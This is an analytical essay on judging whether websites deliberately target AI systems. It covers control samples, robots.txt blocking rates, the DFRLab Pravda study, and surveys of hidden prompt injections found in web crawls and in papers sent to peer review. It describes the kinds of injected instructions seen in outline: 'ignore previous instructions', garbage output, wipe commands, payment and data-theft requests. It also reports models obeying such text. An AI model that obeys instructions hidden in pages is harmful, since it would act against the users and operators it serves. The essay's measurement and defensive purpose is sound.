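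Imagine that 80% of the sites in an attack network run an obscure plugin that inserts zero-width characters, that 3% of ordinary sites run it, and that nothing else produces the characters. With ordinary sites as controls, the likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 3, or about 27. If the analyst instead chooses controls with matching plugins, 80% of them will have the plugin too, and the ratio drops to 1. The analyst would then report that the characters are normal for sites of this type, even if the attackers installed the plugin to insert them. *The curse of dimensionality*, a study of childhood diarrhoea in Kenya, uses the term overmatching for a related mistake, where nearly everyone in a matched group has the same exposure, leaving little to compare.

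To decide whether to match controls on a property, the analyst should consider why the suspect site or file has it. A site is in Persian because its readers read Persian, so matching on language is safe. An attacker might have chosen a plugin to deliver the artifact, so the plugin is part of what the analyst is testing. A publishing system can be chosen for either kind of reason. In doubtful cases, the analyst should report the result with and without the match.

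### Collections of clean files

People who write malware signatures have used control samples for years. Many of them write in YARA, a language for rules that search files for telltale patterns. In 2019 the malware-scanning service VirusTotal began letting its customers test their rules, free of charge, against a million harmless files from a software library kept by NIST. VirusTotal's *Test your YARA rules against a collection of goodware* (2019) explains that a search usually took less than a minute. Trail of Bits' current guidance, *YARA-X Rule Authoring*, calls a rule that fires on Windows system files "useless".

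Many rules in circulation would fail the test. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville, Hamdaqa and Chouchen, 2026) collected YARA rules from 1,853 public code repositories and examined the 14,595 that appeared in at least three of them. The rules averaged more than 99 out of 100 on an automatic check of how well they were written, but some raised many false alarms when run on clean files. One rule, meant to find text in a common encoding called base64, raised 1,337 false alarms on a collection that the paper's abstract puts at 2,000 files. Another, which looked for an ordinary Windows function, raised 372. Both rules would probably look sensible to someone who had examined only malware.

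Collections of clean files are also biased. Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville and colleagues used system files from fresh Windows installations and popular programs from download sites, so their collection can't show how a rule treats software that a small company wrote for itself. AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test September 2025* (2025), a test of antivirus products, indicates how common the clean files are, which helps readers tell false alarms that affect many people from those that affect few.

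### Popular sites and the rest of the web

Web security researchers also tend to sample popular sites. Zhang, Yang and Pellegrino (2026), in *You Get What You Sample*, reviewed 107 web security papers from 2020 to 2024 that used samples of sites, and 87 of them took their sample from the top of a popularity ranking. They then crawled the 500,000 highest-ranked domains on Tranco, a widely used ranking, looked for common security flaws, and checked how well smaller samples reproduced their overall rate.

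Estimates from samples of the top of the list were off by up to 8.7 percentage points and were nearly always too high. Their typical error was 2.6 points, compared with less than 0.3 for random samples. In shorter lists, the error reached 10.6 points and the estimates were sometimes too low. Adding random sites to a block of top sites didn't help much, because the random sites mostly offset the error from the top sites.

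A random sample also gives the wrong rate if it is drawn from the wrong population. Random samples from Tranco, whatever their size, understated the overall rate of flaws by about 30% compared with 24.8 million hosts in Common Crawl. No single correction would fix this, because the direction of the error depended on the type of flaw. Flaws in how sites declare file types were far more common in Common Crawl (16% against 0.4%), while flaws in protection against injected content were more common on Tranco (24% against 15%).

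Part of the 30% gap comes from how Zhang and colleagues counted. Their Tranco percentages are shares of all 500,000 listed domains, but only 435,868 of those still led to an address, so dead domains count as free of flaws. Leaving them out would shrink the gap to about 20%. They also visited the Tranco sites with a live browser but read the Common Crawl pages from an archive, so they did not examine the two groups in quite the same way.

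Measuring how common a rare feature is takes a large sample. One of the flaws affected 0.76% of the top 100,000 domains. A random sample of 2,000 domains estimated that rate to within a twentieth of its value only 10% of the time, and a sample of 4,000 only 22% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest starting with 2% of the population and doubling the sample until the estimate settles. For this flaw, their procedure continued until it covered the whole list. An analyst with 300 controls can therefore show that a rare artifact's rate is below 1%, but cannot measure the rate itself.

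The percentages are for ordinary security flaws, so nobody should apply them to hidden instructions or odd characters, though the lesson about where to find controls also applies there. The controls for an obscure regional news site should be other obscure regional news sites, and the top of a popularity list contains hardly any.

### What Common Crawl and the scanners miss

Common Crawl is the obvious source for obscure sites, though its copy of the web is incomplete. The October 2025 snapshot has 2.6 billion pages from 47 million hosts. Common Crawl finds pages through earlier crawls, sitemaps and news feeds, and uses the links between sites to decide how much of each site to fetch, so a server that nobody links to may never appear. Its crawler also obeys robots.txt, so sites that block it are missing, which makes the archive a poor source for estimating how many sites block crawlers. The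 archive holds saved files, so an analyst can't use it to watch what a page does in a live browser.

Internet-wide scanners such as Censys and Shodan go through IP addresses and record what responds, whether or not anyone links to it. Khodayari and colleagues found their extra cases through these two services, on 1,757 hosts compared with 285 in Common Crawl. But a scanner that has only an IP address generally gets the server's default page. It can miss other websites that share the address, and it usually won't reach articles several clicks below a front page, which is where the zero-width characters were.

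Host counts from scanners can also overstate the number of independent samples. One template in the data, an order to repeat a fixed string indefinitely, accounts for 1,018 hosts. Common Crawl contributed only 285 hosts, so at least 733 of these came from the scanners. Hundreds of operators may have added the text separately, or a single operator or product may have put it on every machine. An analyst who draws controls from these hosts should find out which happened before treating them as independent.

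## Crawler directives and sitemaps

Control samples are unusually easy to collect for robots.txt because every site that has the file publishes it at the same address, and Common Crawl keeps dated copies. Several research teams have used these files to count how many sites turn AI crawlers away. Their counts can help check whether an open robots.txt file on a propaganda site is evidence that the site is inviting AI companies to train on it.

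### How the files work

A robots.txt file consists of groups. Each group names one or more crawlers, or uses an asterisk for all of them, and lists the paths they may or may not fetch.

Under the current standard, IETF's *Robots Exclusion Protocol (REP)* (2022), a crawler follows the group that names it and uses the asterisk group only if there is none. Suppose the asterisk group closes /drafts/ and a separate group for OpenAI's GPTBot closes /photos/. GPTBot may then fetch /drafts/, while crawlers without their own group must stay out. The owner probably didn't intend this, but the file looks as if it gives OpenAI special access.

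If a request for robots.txt returns a "not found" error, the crawler may fetch everything, so site owners who don't want AI companies to crawl their sites have to opt out.

AI crawlers vary in whether they obey robots.txt. For *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2025), Liu, Luo and colleagues set up two websites whose robots.txt files barred AI crawlers, then waited six months. Nine AI crawlers visited unprompted, and seven of them obeyed the file, including GPTBot and Common Crawl's CCBot. ByteDance's Bytespider requested the file but did not obey it. The team also tested 23 crawlers that outside developers run to fetch pages for ChatGPT users, and 20 never requested the file. An open robots.txt file therefore matters a good deal for training data and much less for some of the tools that read pages on request.

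A robots.txt file can also give the address of a sitemap. According to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, CCBot uses any sitemap it finds there, though it usually archives only a random subset of a site's pages. Listing a sitemap is routine, and Yoast, which makes a popular search plugin, recommends it in its guide *WordPress robots.txt*.

The newer llms.txt is a proposed file that gives language models a simplified version of a site's content to use when answering questions. Its presence doesn't show that anyone placed it deliberately. HTTP Archive's *SEO* (2025), part of a yearly survey of how websites are built, reports the file on about 2.1% of sites. All in One SEO, a search-marketing plugin that leaves a comment in the files it generates, produced around 40% of them, so some site owners may not know they have one.

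### Files that nobody edited

WordPress, the most widely used publishing system, automatically generates a robots.txt file. WP Kama's *robots.txt in WordPress* reproduces the default file, which closes the administration area to all crawlers, leaves everything else open and links to a sitemap.

Even people who strongly object to AI training tend to leave the default robots.txt file unchanged. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists, most of them professionals, and 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After reading a short explanation, three-quarters of those who understood it said they would probably use robots.txt. The team then looked at 1,182 artists' websites, most of which used one of eight hosting services. Four of the eight gave customers no way to change the file. Only the paid version of Wix allowed unrestricted editing, and none of the artists using it had edited the file. Squarespace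 has a simple switch for turning away AI crawlers, which 17% of the artists on that service had used.

A block can be a default too. The hosting service Carbonmade turns away GPTBot and CCBot for all its customers.

### The DFRLab study

The Pravda network is the best-known case in which researchers have pointed to these files. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) writes in *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026) that the network's presence in Common Crawl "is due in part to" how it configures its robots.txt and sitemap.

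DFRLab opens by calling the network's intent to shape chatbots' answers almost certain, citing earlier investigations, though other researchers dispute this. It uses these files to explain how the pages got into the archive and doesn't infer intent from them, but a reader can easily conflate the two claims.

Common Crawl held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. A robots.txt rule against CCBot would have kept them all out, so the open file was a cause of their inclusion, as it was for every other site in the archive. The sitemap presumably helped CCBot find pages. DFRLab prints screenshots of parts of both files but doesn't compare them with those of ordinary news sites. By default, WordPress produces an open robots.txt that includes a sitemap address.

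The files are also a poor explanation for the timing. DFRLab mentions no change to them in November 2024, and suggests that the rise came from the domain "becoming higher value to the Common Crawl bot". Common Crawl gives priority to well-linked sites, so a site that gains links will get more visits from CCBot even if its robots.txt stays the same. Anyone can check this by comparing Common Crawl's copies of the file from before and after the jump. If they are identical, the file allowed CCBot to fetch the pages but doesn't explain the increase.

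The sitemap did not get the whole site archived either. DFRLab found that the number of pages it listed grew much faster than the number in Common Crawl.

DFRLab calls 40,000 pages "paltry" next to the billions in the archive. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) counted 8.26 million pages from Russian state media in the English part of FineWeb, a filtered version of Common Crawl that developers use for training. That is about 200 times as many, although the count covers twelve years and includes an article again each time a new crawl picks it up. DFRLab still expects the Pravda pages to skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. This is more plausible for subjects that few other sources cover than for the war in general.

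### What Llama could recite

Pages in Common Crawl don't necessarily end up in a model's training data, because developers filter the archive first. For example, *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for 34 European languages. Its developers used blacklists to remove domains linked to propaganda, then dropped about 5% of the Russian documents because of their topics.

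DFRLab looked for propaganda inside Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that continues text and was not trained as a chatbot. The researchers entered the opening of a known article and checked whether the model produced the rest. A long word-for-word match is hard to explain unless the model saw the text during training.

The model's knowledge cutoff is December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed. DFRLab acknowledges that the test therefore can't show whether any model has been trained on the network's output. It bases its statement that training data "has already been compromised" on other material.

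The clearest match was a January 2023 article in which the Russian state broadcaster RT repeated a false story about US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year, and the model reproduced it almost word for word. This is good evidence of reach but hardly any evidence that RT intended to influence AI, because ChatGPT was about two months old and RT had been publishing for human readers for years. If an ordinary propaganda article can end up in a model this way, a text's presence in a model doesn't show that its publisher intended to put it there.

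DFRLab then tried Doppelgänger, another long-running Russian operation. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from its site Reliable Russian News during 2023, but the researchers couldn't get the model to reproduce any of the content. They conclude that archiving doesn't guarantee that a developer will train on a page. That is true, but the test is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because a model can train on a text without being able to recite it. In a related test, Cui, Zha and colleagues found that open-source models had memorised only 93 of 2,622 sentences taken from websites (*The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*). The RT article may also have had more copies than any one Doppelgänger article. The result isn't evidence of what Doppelgänger's operators wanted, because they would have had the same aims if Meta's filters had let everything through.

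The third comparison was with Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public-relations firms that spread state media content under other names. Many of their sites are in Common Crawl, but the pages DFRLab checked contained no article text because the sites load their articles with JavaScript, which CCBot doesn't run.

This is weak evidence that Glassbridge's operators weren't interested in AI, since someone designing a site for CCBot would have avoided the problem. But Google's crawler does run JavaScript, according to Yoast's guide, so operators who only checked whether their articles appeared in Google would have noticed nothing wrong. Similarly, most news sites have readable pages, so Pravda's don't show that its operators had AI in mind.

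Press releases on the Glassbridge sites were an exception. They loaded without JavaScript, and the model could recite almost word for word one about a Chinese state television documentary on the Iraq War. DFRLab's screenshot of that release comes from PR Newswire, which distributes press releases widely, so the model may have learned it from a copy elsewhere. The model could also recite phone numbers from ordinary company announcements.

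### Reputable and misinformation sites

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) is the best source for judging how unusual Pravda's open robots.txt file is. The researchers compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using labels from Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news outlets for accuracy and political bias. They fetched each site's robots.txt file from seven locations around the world and searched it for mentions of 63 AI crawlers.

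Among sites with a valid file, 60.0% of reputable sites completely blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. On average, reputable sites named 15.5 AI crawlers and misinformation sites named fewer than one.

The gap is recent. In September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot, 23% of the reputable sites blocked an AI crawler. The share reached 50% by January 2024 and nearly 60% by May 2025. Over the same period, the share of misinformation sites blocking one rose only from 4.6% to 9.2%. Most of the change came from reputable publishers editing their robots.txt files, so a propaganda site could look unusually welcoming to AI crawlers even if its owner changed nothing.

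This also affects what ends up in training data. Li and colleagues found that government-controlled outlets supplied 39% of the state-media pages in English web crawls in 2013 and 93% in 2025. (Using older labels of which outlets are controlled, the share rose from 33% to 82%.) The last big jump came after mid-2024, when pages from independent public broadcasters fell several-fold while pages from controlled outlets changed far less. Li and colleagues attribute this to publishers opting out of crawling.

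Popularity could explain some of the difference between the two groups, since bigger sites have more staff to maintain such files. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues checked where the blocking sites stood in the Tranco popularity ranking. The two groups looked similar for roughly the first 10,000 ranks and then diverged, so they concluded that popularity alone doesn't account for the gap. This check is fairly weak because it compares the ranks of blocking sites, not the blocking rates of equally popular sites. Of the 14 misinformation sites they looked at in the top 10,000, four (29%) blocked an AI crawler. That is three times the rate for misinformation sites overall, which suggests that popularity matters somewhat, although 14 sites is very few.

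The study didn't control for the organisation's size or how it makes money, though it lists both as possible influences. A newspaper that hopes to sell its archive to OpenAI has a reason to block GPTBot. A site that depends on attention or government funding has less to lose by allowing the crawler.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found a similar pattern among 3,668 news outlets. GPTBot was disallowed by 55.4% of outlets with high ratings for factual reporting and 3.7% of those with low ratings. Both studies used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, so any bias in the ratings would affect both.

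A site can block a crawler even if its robots.txt file allows it. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested home pages under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, and 25.6% of misinformation sites and 24.8% of reputable sites refused. The owners may not have chosen this, since Liu and colleagues found that the hosting service Weebly refuses ClaudeBot on its customers' behalf.

### Two likelihood ratios

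The figures from Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues yield a likelihood ratio for each of two claims. In both ratios, an open file is one that doesn't completely block any AI crawler.

The first claim is that a news site publishes misinformation. An open file appears on 90.9% of misinformation sites and 40.0% of reputable ones, so it is about 2.3 times as common on misinformation sites. If one news site in ten were a misinformation site, finding an open file would raise the probability from 10% to about 20%. A block is more informative because it is 6.6 times as common on reputable sites, and finding one would lower the probability from 10% to less than 2%.

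Counting working sites with no robots.txt file as open changes little. The shares become about 93% and 42%, a ratio of 2.2. In September 2023 the ratio was only about 1.2 (95.4% against 77%), so an untouched file is better evidence now than it was then.

The second claim is that a misinformation site is courting AI models, meaning that its owner set it up to get its content into them. Testing this claim requires comparing misinformation sites that court models with those that don't. Nobody has measured how many sites in the first group have an open file, but the share can't exceed 100%. The rate for misinformation sites in general is 90.9%, so the ratio between the two groups' rates can't be much higher than 100 ÷ 90.9, or 1.1.

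This treats misinformation sites in general as a stand-in for those that aren't courting models, which is a good approximation if courting is uncommon. If half of all misinformation sites courted models, the ceiling would be about 1.2, which is still very weak evidence. An analyst who starts with a 10% probability that a propaganda site is courting models should move to about 11% after seeing its open robots.txt file.

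So the ratio of 2.3 doesn't help in judging whether Pravda targets AI. It distinguishes unreliable news sites from reliable ones, and Pravda was already known to publish propaganda. If Pravda's robots.txt file had blocked AI crawlers, that would have been real evidence against the accusation.

### Rates across the wider web

Reputable publishers are the unusual group here. Apart from early 2025 snapshots, several counts with different samples and definitions show that the web as a whole looks much more like the misinformation sites.

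*State of Web Access 2026* (Zyte, 2026) covers 11,100 prominent landing pages. Zyte sells web-scraping tools. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) drew a random sample of start-up websites for *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*. They sell measurements of how visible companies are in AI answers, but they fixed their method before collecting the data.

| Sites | When | What the file does | Share | Source |
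|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites in general | 2025 | Names GPTBot | 4.2–4.5% | HTTP Archive |
| Million most visited | 2025 | Blocks GPTBot | 10.6% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| Thousand most visited | 2025 | Blocks GPTBot | 25.2% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| Shopping sites | 2025 | Blocks GPTBot | 4.0% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| Landing pages | 2026 | Blocks an AI crawler by name | 12.7% | Zyte |
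| Newspapers | 2026 | Blocks an AI crawler by name | 64% | Zyte |
| 569 start-ups | October 2026 | Blocks an AI training crawler | 3.2% | Mehri and colleagues |

In May 2025, 4.8% of the misinformation sites blocked GPTBot, about the same share as among shopping sites. An analyst who compares a propaganda site's robots.txt file with that of the *New York Times* will find it strikingly open, even though it is about as open as a furniture shop's.

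The rates are rising, but slowly after an initial rush. Calvano, in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, counted almost 125,000 sites with rules for GPTBot in August 2023, the month OpenAI explained how to block it, and 578,000 by November. HTTP Archive's web-wide figure for sites naming GPTBot rose by about 55% between 2024 and 2025. Some of this growth is automatic, because services such as Squarespace and Cloudflare can add the rules for their customers. Mehri and colleagues also found a newer kind of line, Content-Signal, on 4.6% of the start-ups' sites. It states whether the owner allows the site to be used for search, AI answers and AI training. Cloudflare has said it will add the line to files it manages.

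### More informative directives

A rule that explicitly admits AI crawlers looks more revealing than a file that merely doesn't block them, since somebody had to write the crawler's name. Such rules are also much rarer, and Zyte found them on 1.8% of landing pages. If every site that tried to attract AI models had one, the likelihood ratio would be as high as 56. Among newspapers, however, 10% explicitly admit an AI crawler, so the maximum for them is 10. The real ratio is probably far below either figure, because a site that wants AI crawlers to visit gains little from a rule allowing what is already allowed by default.

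Many explicit invitations also have commercial explanations. Liu and colleagues found that 79 of 40,455 consistently popular sites named GPTBot and gave it full access. These sites include the drug company Novartis, the airline Icelandair, two US universities and many sites belonging to Vox Media, which has a licensing deal with OpenAI. Liu and colleagues say they also include popular right-wing misinformation sites, and suggest that these may want to spread misinformation to language models, but offer no further evidence of that motive. Other people want to appear in chatbots' answers. Cloudflare's *From Googlebot to GPTBot* (2025) quotes the Dutch software maker Pieter Levels, who is "100% fine with AI crawlers" for this reason.

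A file that admits some crawlers and excludes others is more specific still, but licensing agreements may explain it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti give this explanation for *Le Monde*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, which all admit OpenAI's crawlers but exclude other AI companies'. The explanation isn't always public. In May 2024, more than ten sites owned by the publisher Future dropped their rules against GPTBot and changed nothing else in the file. Three months later, Future's chief executive said the company had no partnership with OpenAI.

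Site owners also produce odd combinations of rules by mistake. Cui and colleagues found 5,880 cases in which a site's rules for CCBot conflicted with its rules for an AI company's own crawler. An owner who blocks GPTBot but forgets CCBot may still supply text to OpenAI through Common Crawl.

A better sign of courting would be a file that allows every company's training crawlers, including those of companies with no licensing deals, but blocks search engines and archives. This would lose the site human readers and make it harder to investigate, which few ordinary owners would want. Mehri and colleagues looked for a milder version, in which a site blocks an AI search crawler but allows all the training crawlers. They found it on none of the 569 start-up sites, which puts the rate among such companies below about 0.7%. An analyst who found the full pattern on a news site would still need to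 rule out a badly written file and check how common the pattern is among similar news sites.

Pages served only to AI crawlers would be stronger evidence of an attack than any line in robots.txt. An analyst can check for them by requesting a page as an ordinary browser, requesting it again under an AI crawler's name with everything else unchanged, and then repeating the first request. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues used this sequence for home pages and discarded sites whose two ordinary responses differed. When the crawler gets a different response, it is usually a refusal. Liu and colleagues estimate that 14% of the 10,000 most popular sites refuse two of Anthropic's crawlers in this way. A readable article with different claims would be suspicious, but it could also come from a defensive tool that feeds crawlers decoy text.

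Requesting a page while posing as GPTBot can miss a careful operator's attack, because OpenAI publishes the network addresses that GPTBot uses, so a server can recognise an impostor and send it the ordinary page. Common Crawl's archive avoids this problem for its own crawler, CCBot, because it contains what the server sent to CCBot. The analyst can compare that copy with one the Internet Archive saved at about the same time, after allowing for edits and for text that only appears when a browser runs the page's code.

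## Hidden instructions and crawler traps

A site can have an open robots.txt file because nobody ever looked at it, but somebody has to write a sentence telling AI systems to ignore their previous instructions. The wording shows that it was meant for a machine, though the writer may not own the site. Disputes about such text are therefore mostly about what the writer wanted. Some site owners go further and build traps that feed crawlers endless junk. They intend to disrupt the crawlers, though many would call it self-defence.

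### From 27,860 matches to 12,075 cases

The largest count of these instructions comes from the April 2026 study by Khodayari and colleagues, which is also the source of the numbers in the false-alarm calculation. They searched 1.2 billion Common Crawl pages for 3,963 phrases drawn from research papers, industry reports and published attacks, with synonyms swapped in. The search found 27,860 matches. After checking, 12,075 (43%) remained, on 285 of 24.8 million hosts, or about one host in 87,000.

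The researchers checked each match by looking at the surrounding text and its position on the page. They grouped similar matches, read a random sample of 1,000 to learn what the harmless ones looked like (tutorials, code examples, documentation), and gave closely similar matches the same label. They reviewed the rest by hand. A match counted if the text worked as an instruction to a machine and wasn't a quotation or an explanation. They did not consider why the text was written, so a "validated" prompt injection may have been written as a joke.

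The results depend heavily on the rule of accepting header matches without these checks. The combined dataset adds 3,312 cases from Censys and Shodan, and 7,887 of its 15,387 cases come from headers. In Common Crawl alone, excluding the 5,408 header cases lowers the confirmed share from 43% to 30%. An analyst who searches only page text should expect a share closer to 30%.

A few sites also have a large effect on the totals. Five of the ten most widespread templates came from at most six hosts, and together they make up 28% of all cases. One of them, an order to send the user to a particular website, appeared 1,262 times on a single host.

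### Who controls the text

In the combined dataset, 78.4% of cases were in "first-party" content, the parts of a site that its operator controls. Another 20.1% were in contributors' material, such as job ads, and 1.4% were in users' posts. A plugin, a hosting company or an intruder may have inserted some of the first-party cases.

In Common Crawl, user posts made up only 1.8% of the cases but accounted for 81 of the 285 hosts, and contributors' material accounted for another 25. A headline saying that 285 websites had planted instructions for AI would probably be wrong about more than a third of them.

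### Six purposes that overlap

Two researchers on the team read groups of similar prompts and gave each group one or more purposes, judging by the wording.

| Purpose | Label in the study | Cases | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system | Offensive | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting data | Defensive | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Identifying bots | Defensive | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | Underspecified | 2,632 | 121 |
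| Improving a reputation | Offensive | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | Offensive | 13 | 10 |

The cases in the table add up to 20,249, because many of the 15,387 have more than one purpose.

Of the disruption cases, 95% are what Khodayari and colleagues call garbage injection, which means instructions to return random numbers, repeat a word or produce other nonsense. A site owner who wants to keep scrapers away has a good reason to write such instructions, so the word "offensive" can wrongly suggest an attacker.

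The host counts suggest that many owners did. Disruptive text appeared on 1,864 hosts and data-protection text on 1,795. There are only 2,042 hosts altogether, so at least 1,617 had both, or about 87% of the hosts with disruptive text. About a thousand hosts share a single template, which could distort this, but even without them, at least 599 of the remaining 1,024 had both.

The 157 orders to run destructive commands and 13 attempts to steal data, about 1% of the total, come closer to what most people would call an attack. Some of these also look like jokes. One is an instruction for any language model reading the page to email its prompt data to the author, along with a limerick about cheese.

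Concealment doesn't reveal the purpose either. Khodayari and colleagues classify 87% of the cases as invisible to human visitors. Most of those are in places that browsers never display, such as headers and comments in the page's code. The figure is probably somewhat high, because it includes text whose contrast with the background is below the usual accessibility minimum, much of which people can still read. Invisibility may well help detect injected instructions, as they suggest, but an owner who only wants to annoy scrapers will also hide the text so that it doesn't bother human readers.

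### Five million cabbages

In *Consent, LLM scrapers, and poisoning the well*, the blogger Eric Bailey explains why he put one of these instructions on his site. He says he felt numb when he learned that OpenAI had taken his writing without permission. He didn't trust crawlers to obey robots.txt, and worried that a long list of blocked AI crawlers might mark a site as worth scraping. So he added a hidden line after each post telling language models to print the word "cabbage" an enormous number of times. He wanted to protect his writing by making it expensive to scrape, and hoped the line might crash a model. He also hid the line from screen readers so that it wouldn't get in the way of people who use them.

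Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, included one of Bailey's posts in a March 2026 list of indicators of compromise. Security teams use such lists to decide which addresses to watch or block, and this one also contains a phishing site and a scam advertisement. Unit 42's article rates the cabbage line as low severity, a class it describes as "playful, protective or non-malicious". But the list doesn't include the ratings, so a company that loads it into a filter will treat Bailey's post the same way as the phishing site and the scam advertisement.

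Khodayari and colleagues quote the same line as an example of system disruption, one of the purposes they classify as offensive. That is reasonable, since Bailey did hope to break something, but the line would fit equally well under data protection.

The line also shows how similar wording can spread. Go Make Things' *Poisoning the AI well* explains that its author discussed the problem with Bailey and another friend on Mastodon, liked the idea and put a version on every page of his own site. His version asks for a sea shanty. Bell wrote in a repost of *Consent, LLM scrapers, and poisoning the well* that the web design site Piccalilli would probably start doing something similar.

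These posts weaken Forcepoint's suggestion that shared templates are a sign of organised tooling. One of the ten cases in Sewani's report for the company, *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, is a paragraph hidden from both sighted visitors and screen readers. Sewani suggests that several actors share a toolkit and that the paragraph may be a probe to find vulnerable AI systems. The sea shanty line is hidden in the same two ways, and its author got the idea from friends.

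Bailey's line may not achieve much. Search Engine Land's *Hidden prompt injection* describes a 2025 test in which the line had no effect when ChatGPT and Perplexity summarised a post containing it. The test doesn't show whether the line disrupts the scrapers that collect training data, which were Bailey's main target.

### Google's three stages

Google published a scan of Common Crawl in April 2026 that used a different method to remove harmless matches. The initial phrase search mostly turned up writing about prompt injection. Google then used Gemini to classify the intent of each suspicious passage and whether it belonged to the document or seemed out of place. People reviewed the remaining passages.

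Checking whether a passage fits the page is useful, because a quoted attack is normal in a tutorial on attacks but out of place in a restaurant menu. However, someone could hide a real instruction among a tutorial's examples. The text could also mislead the model that is classifying it, a risk that Khodayari and colleagues raise about such detectors in general.

Help Net Security reports that the pranks Google found included "Tweet like a bird" and that the helpful guidance included a request that users check the facts for themselves. One site tried to deter AI agents by luring them to a page that never stops sending text. Google printed one attempt at data theft, which it judged to be a site author's experiment. It did not see significant use of the data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet adopted that research at scale.

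Google found the 32% increase in malicious cases by repeating the scan on several versions of the archive, but it gave no counts, so the increase is hard to interpret. Chance could easily explain a rise from 25 cases to 33, but not one from 2,500 to 3,300 if the cases were independent. They often aren't. In the data from Khodayari and colleagues, one template appeared on 1,463 pages from two hosts, so the total can change a lot if a crawler happens to fetch more pages from one site. Google took the increase as a sign of growing interest among attackers. That is plausible, since AI agents have become more capable and so make better targets, but the percentage alone is weak evidence for it.

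### Malicious pages, and whether they worked

Some pages are hard to explain as benign. Unit 42's main case is an advertisement for "military glasses" with a fake discount and fabricated customer comments. The page's code contains 24 attempts to persuade an AI ad checker to approve the ad. The fake comments are the best evidence of purpose, because they show that the seller was also deceiving people.

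Another site in Unit 42's list has a hidden instruction to send $5,000 to a PayPal account. It is also one of Sewani's ten cases, so adding the two reports' counts together would count it twice. Zscaler, another security company, describes a page that looks like developer documentation but contains hidden instructions for AI agents and a payment link.

Other cases are less clear than their labels suggest. Unit 42 sorts its findings by "attacker intent", but it bases its severity ratings on how much damage an instruction would do if an AI system obeyed it. It therefore gave a critical rating to a page whose hidden text told AI systems to stop scraping and included commands to wipe and crash the machine. Google saw similar commands and thought most of them were experiments or pranks. The two judgments are compatible, because the severity rating isn't evidence that the author was a criminal.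 A company deciding what its agents may run should still care about the possible damage, whatever the author intended.

Several of Sewani's readings are doubtful for the same reason. Sewani classifies one page's request for a secret API key, a kind of password for software, as attempted theft. The same text includes an instruction to AI systems not to analyse the code or "spit out the flag". In hacking contests, a flag is the hidden answer players look for, so this may well be a puzzle whose author wanted to stop people from solving it with AI. Another instruction is in a code comment labelled "AI funnies". Sewani thinks the label is meant to mislead anyone who inspects the page, but the simpler explanation is that the author found the instruction funny.

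None of these reports documents a successful attack. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such a page had fooled an advertisement checker in actual use. Sewani writes that in every case "a real-world action executes", but gives no example of an agent carrying out any of the ten orders. Google searched an archive, so it could not have seen whether an attack succeeded.

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether 13 models would obey an instruction in a page they were asked to summarise. Across all four page formats, the models followed it in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The three smallest, each with at most 8 billion parameters, accounted for 50 of the 81.

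The format also mattered. Models obeyed in 3.9% of runs when they received the page as plain text, compared with 1.1% for the page's full code, 1.1% for a snapshot of the displayed page and 0.2% for the raw server response. The researchers think this is because plain text lacks the markup that shows a line was hidden. The full-code figure slightly understates how often models obey, since a fifth of those runs failed, mostly because the page was too long.

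Recognising an instruction didn't always protect a model. In six runs, the model pointed out the instruction and followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

A model that is only writing a summary can't send money or delete files, so these rates don't show what an agent with access to a bank account would do. Commercial assistants also behave differently from one another. In Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants*, one obeyed a hidden line and three warned the user about it.

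### The same hidden text for opposite purposes

The best evidence that hidden instructions work outside the laboratory comes from conference organisers who were trying to catch cheats.

Authors had used the technique first. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that researchers were hiding instructions in papers on the preprint server arXiv to influence AI-assisted peer review. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) counts 18 such papers, with hidden text ranging from a simple demand for a positive review to a detailed framework for the evaluation. The requests for praise weaken any claim that the text was a trap for lazy reviewers, because an instruction to include an odd word would have caught them just as well.

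Conferences then adopted the idea. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025) describes hidden text that leaves a recognisable trace in a review if the reviewer had an AI write it. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, had two reviewing policies in 2026, one of which banned AI from every stage of reviewing, with an exception in ICML's *LLM Policy* for things like spelling checkers. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, a team led by Nihar Shah put hidden instructions into every submitted paper and identified hundreds of reviewers who were using AI when they weren't allowed to.

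*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because 398 reciprocal reviewers had broken the rules. Reciprocal reviewers review in exchange for having their own papers considered.

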